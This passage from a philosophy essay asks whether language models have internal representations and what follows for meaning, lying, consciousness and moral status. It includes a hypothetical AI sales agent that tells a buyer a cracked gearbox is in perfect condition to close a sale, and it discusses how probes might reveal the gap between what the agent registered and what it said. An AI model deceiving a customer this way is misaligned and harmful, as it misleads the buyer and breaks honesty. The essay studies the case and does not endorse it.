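The claim about performance is most plausible for planning. A driver who has learned only a sequence of turns is stuck when a bridge closes, because they can't compare other routes. Similarly, we would expect a model with no states that stand for possible futures to do worse in situations that its stored habits don't cover. But a model trained on trillions of words has many habits, so the difference may appear only in unusual situations.

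If self-knowledge means having true beliefs about one's own beliefs, it requires content at both levels, because the beliefs and the beliefs about them must each be about something. A system without content could still report accurately on itself. Suppose a model's output gives 80% confidence for each of a hundred answers, and 80 of them are right. Its reports are accurate in the way a fuel gauge is, but a car with an accurate gauge doesn't know how much fuel it has. Even this kind of accuracy is hard to establish. According to Millière and Buckner, Keeling and Street argue that reported confidence is unreliable because a model's text is partly random, so asking again may produce a different figure.

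If none of a model's states are about anything, the model has no beliefs to report. If it then wrote "I have no beliefs", that sentence would be true, provided its words mean anything, but the model would not know it was true.

### Whether the words mean anything

A model's words might have meanings even if its internal states represent nothing, because the words might inherit their reference from human speakers, as Mandelkern and Linzen argue. In one of their examples, Lucy reads on an unreliable web page that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, and repeats it to her teacher. What she says is false, because Gödel proved it, but it is still about Peano.

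Saul Kripke, who developed the theory of reference behind this argument, held, however, that a person borrows a name only if she intends to use it as the people she got it from do. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to his pet aardvark isn't talking about the emperor. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that the required intention is very slight, and that they know of no clear argument that models can't have it. But even a slight intention is about something, so if nothing in a model is about anything, explaining how it inherits reference requires a theory without intentions. Koch proposes that a model's design, which makes it continue past usage, can take the place of the intention, and Pepp proposes that mechanical repetition is enough.

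Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that meaning requires the right intentions and that models can't have them. Suppose Sita sees a cricket bat stuck in a window, mistakes it for the flying animal, and says "A bat is stuck in the window". Everyone else can see what it is and assumes she means a cricket bat. Most people would say her statement was false, so her intention must have determined what "bat" meant. Hattiangadi and Schoubye extend this to pronouns, to words such as "tall", and finally to language in general. Sounds and marks could follow any number of conventions, and they think only the speaker's attitudes can determine which are in force. For instance, if someone says there is something in the boot, whether she means footwear or part of a car depends on her variety of English.

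The bat example shows that intentions can settle what a speaker says, but not that a sentence produced without them has no meaning. Emma Borg argues that a model's sentences can have their standing meaning in the language even if the model means nothing by them. On that view, "Warsaw is the capital of Poland" is a true English sentence when a model prints it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could object that waves might wash the same marks into the sand by chance. But the waves would have no connection with English, whereas a model's choice of words, as Lederman and Mahowald can point out, depends throughout on how people have used them. Borg's approach would still leave "A bat is stuck in the window" with two meanings and perhaps nothing to settle which one applies.

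Hattiangadi and Schoubye's case against intentions in language models depends heavily on whether genesis occurs. Their standard is modest. An implicit belief, as they define it, needs internal units that correspond to things and vary with them, and an implicit intention is a connection from such a representation to what the speaker says. They argue that a model can't meet this standard because it encodes "bat" as the same vector whether the text is about animals or cricket. That is true only of the vector that enters the first layer, since attention then revises it to fit the surrounding words. If the revised state also had Wu's three marks and led the model to write "bat", Hattiangadi and Schoubye could hardly deny that the model had an implicit intention. They could still object that a vector is open to endless interpretations, but this is the general problem of what gives any state its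 content.

Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, combines two sources of meaning. Proper names most naturally get their reference from chains of speakers, and colour words get theirs from how a model's internal states mirror the relations between colours. If he is right, the absence of internal representations would affect some of a model's words more than others. "Peano" would still refer to Peano, but "turquoise" would lose part of what gives it a reference.

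Readers of a model's outputs would notice little difference if genesis did not occur. Hattiangadi and Schoubye consider these outputs meaningless but accept that people can gain true beliefs, and even knowledge, from them.

### A false answer about a gearbox

Lying is usually defined as saying something one believes to be false in order to deceive someone. Biologists use "deception" more broadly, to include cases where the deceiver doesn't need beliefs. For example, some orchids resemble female bees so closely that males try to mate with them and carry off their pollen.

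Suppose a car dealer tells a language model agent with access to his stock records to sell a certain car by Friday. According to the records, the gearbox is cracked. A buyer asks about it, and the agent writes "The gearbox is in perfect condition". She buys the car. Whether or not genesis occurs, she now has a false belief and a broken car, partly because of the agent's answer.

If people who deny genesis mean that *the model represents nothing*, then nothing in the agent was about the gearbox. It had no belief that contradicted its answer and no aim of deceiving anyone, so on the usual definition it didn't lie. Hattiangadi and Schoubye would add that the agent didn't say anything, so it didn't say anything false. A probe might still detect that the record contained the word "cracked" and flag the answer, but only as a mismatch between two pieces of text.

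An interpretationist could still disagree, based on what the agent does in other cases. Suppose another buyer wants a cracked gearbox to practise repairing. If the agent tells her the truth, and generally says whatever will sell the car, the best explanation may be that it believes the gearbox is cracked and wants to make the sale. If it writes the same reassuring sentence to everyone, it may only be repeating what sellers usually write.

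On the view that *the model's contents are inherited*, the agent's sentence is about the gearbox and is false, as it would be in a printed advertisement, where only the people who wrote it could be lying. The dealer lied if he expected the agent to say this. If he had no idea that it would, the statement may be false without anyone having lied. Lederman and Mahowald's answer to the problem of new names would change this verdict, because it allows us to ascribe intentions to a model when they best explain its behaviour, and these might include an intention to deceive.

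Suppose that *representation develops gradually*, and that the model has a state that varies with the condition of the gearbox. The agent also avoids any suggestion that a mechanic inspect the car. Researchers shift the state from "cracked" to "sound" and run the conversation again. The agent writes the same sentence, but this time it offers an inspection. That would be good evidence that the agent in the original conversation used the information that the gearbox was cracked while telling the buyer the opposite. This is the kind of gap between belief and speech that Goldstein and Levinstein have in mind. Whether it amounts to a lie would depend on how fully the state had Wu's three marks and how stable its role was, and in some cases there might be no definite answer.

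### Consciousness and moral status

Some theories of consciousness make experience depend on representation. Goldstein and Levinstein describe the view that how things seem to someone can't change unless what her experience represents also changes. On David Rosenthal's version, experiences of colour get their character from their place in a space of similarities, in which red is closer to orange than to yellow. Theories like these would imply that a model that represented nothing had no experiences. Genesis alone wouldn't be enough for experience, because these theories require a special kind of content that a state about grammatical number is unlikely to have.

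Genesis matters less on other theories of consciousness. Biological naturalists hold that consciousness depends on the workings of living, metabolising bodies, so a language model would lack it even if it had rich representations. Theories that emphasise feedback loops, or a central "workspace" that shares information across the system, require architectural features that, according to Millière and Buckner, transformers are broadly agreed to lack. Some philosophers explain representation in terms of experience rather than the reverse, so on their view we would have to decide whether a model is conscious before we could decide whether it represents anything.

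Whether a model without representations could have moral status also depends on what moral status requires. If harming someone means frustrating her desires, and a desire must be about what would satisfy it, a model that represented nothing could not be harmed. Interpretationists might not accept this, because they find desires in patterns of behaviour. Butlin holds that a system has desires only if it pursues goals, uses them in practical reasoning, and has acquired a coherent set of them through learning, which most of today's agents haven't done. If the capacity for pain is enough for moral status, and pain is a bare feeling that represents nothing, the absence of representations wouldn't rule out moral status.

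### Representation without a mind

Coelho Mollo and Millière state that a system can have internal states with content but no mind, understanding of language or consciousness. Shea's theory has the same consequence, since hardly anyone would say that the robot whose voltage represents the distance to its charger believes the charger is near. Goldstein and Levinstein also accept that a robot vacuum cleaner may partly meet some of their conditions for representation. Genesis would make a model eligible for belief or inference in the stricter senses, but each would require more than genesis.

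A model's capacities also depend on what its representations are about. Daniel Stoljar and Zhihe Vincent Zhang, whose argument Millière and Buckner mention, think that a language model could at best draw conclusions about bananas from facts about the word "bananas". They consider this so irrational that the model can't be thinking about bananas. Their argument leaves open the possibility that a model thinks only about words. Such a model would have undergone genesis but still couldn't lie about a gearbox, because it would have no thoughts about gearboxes.

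It may be unclear which part of an agent has the representations. Many agents combine a language model with a memory, a set of tools and software that runs them in a loop. Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether content would belong to the model, to a planning component or to the whole loop over time. In the dealer's agent, the record of the cracked gearbox was in a database, and the model read it only when the buyer asked. If content can belong to the loop, the agent might represent the crack between conversations, even though nothing in the model represents it during that time.
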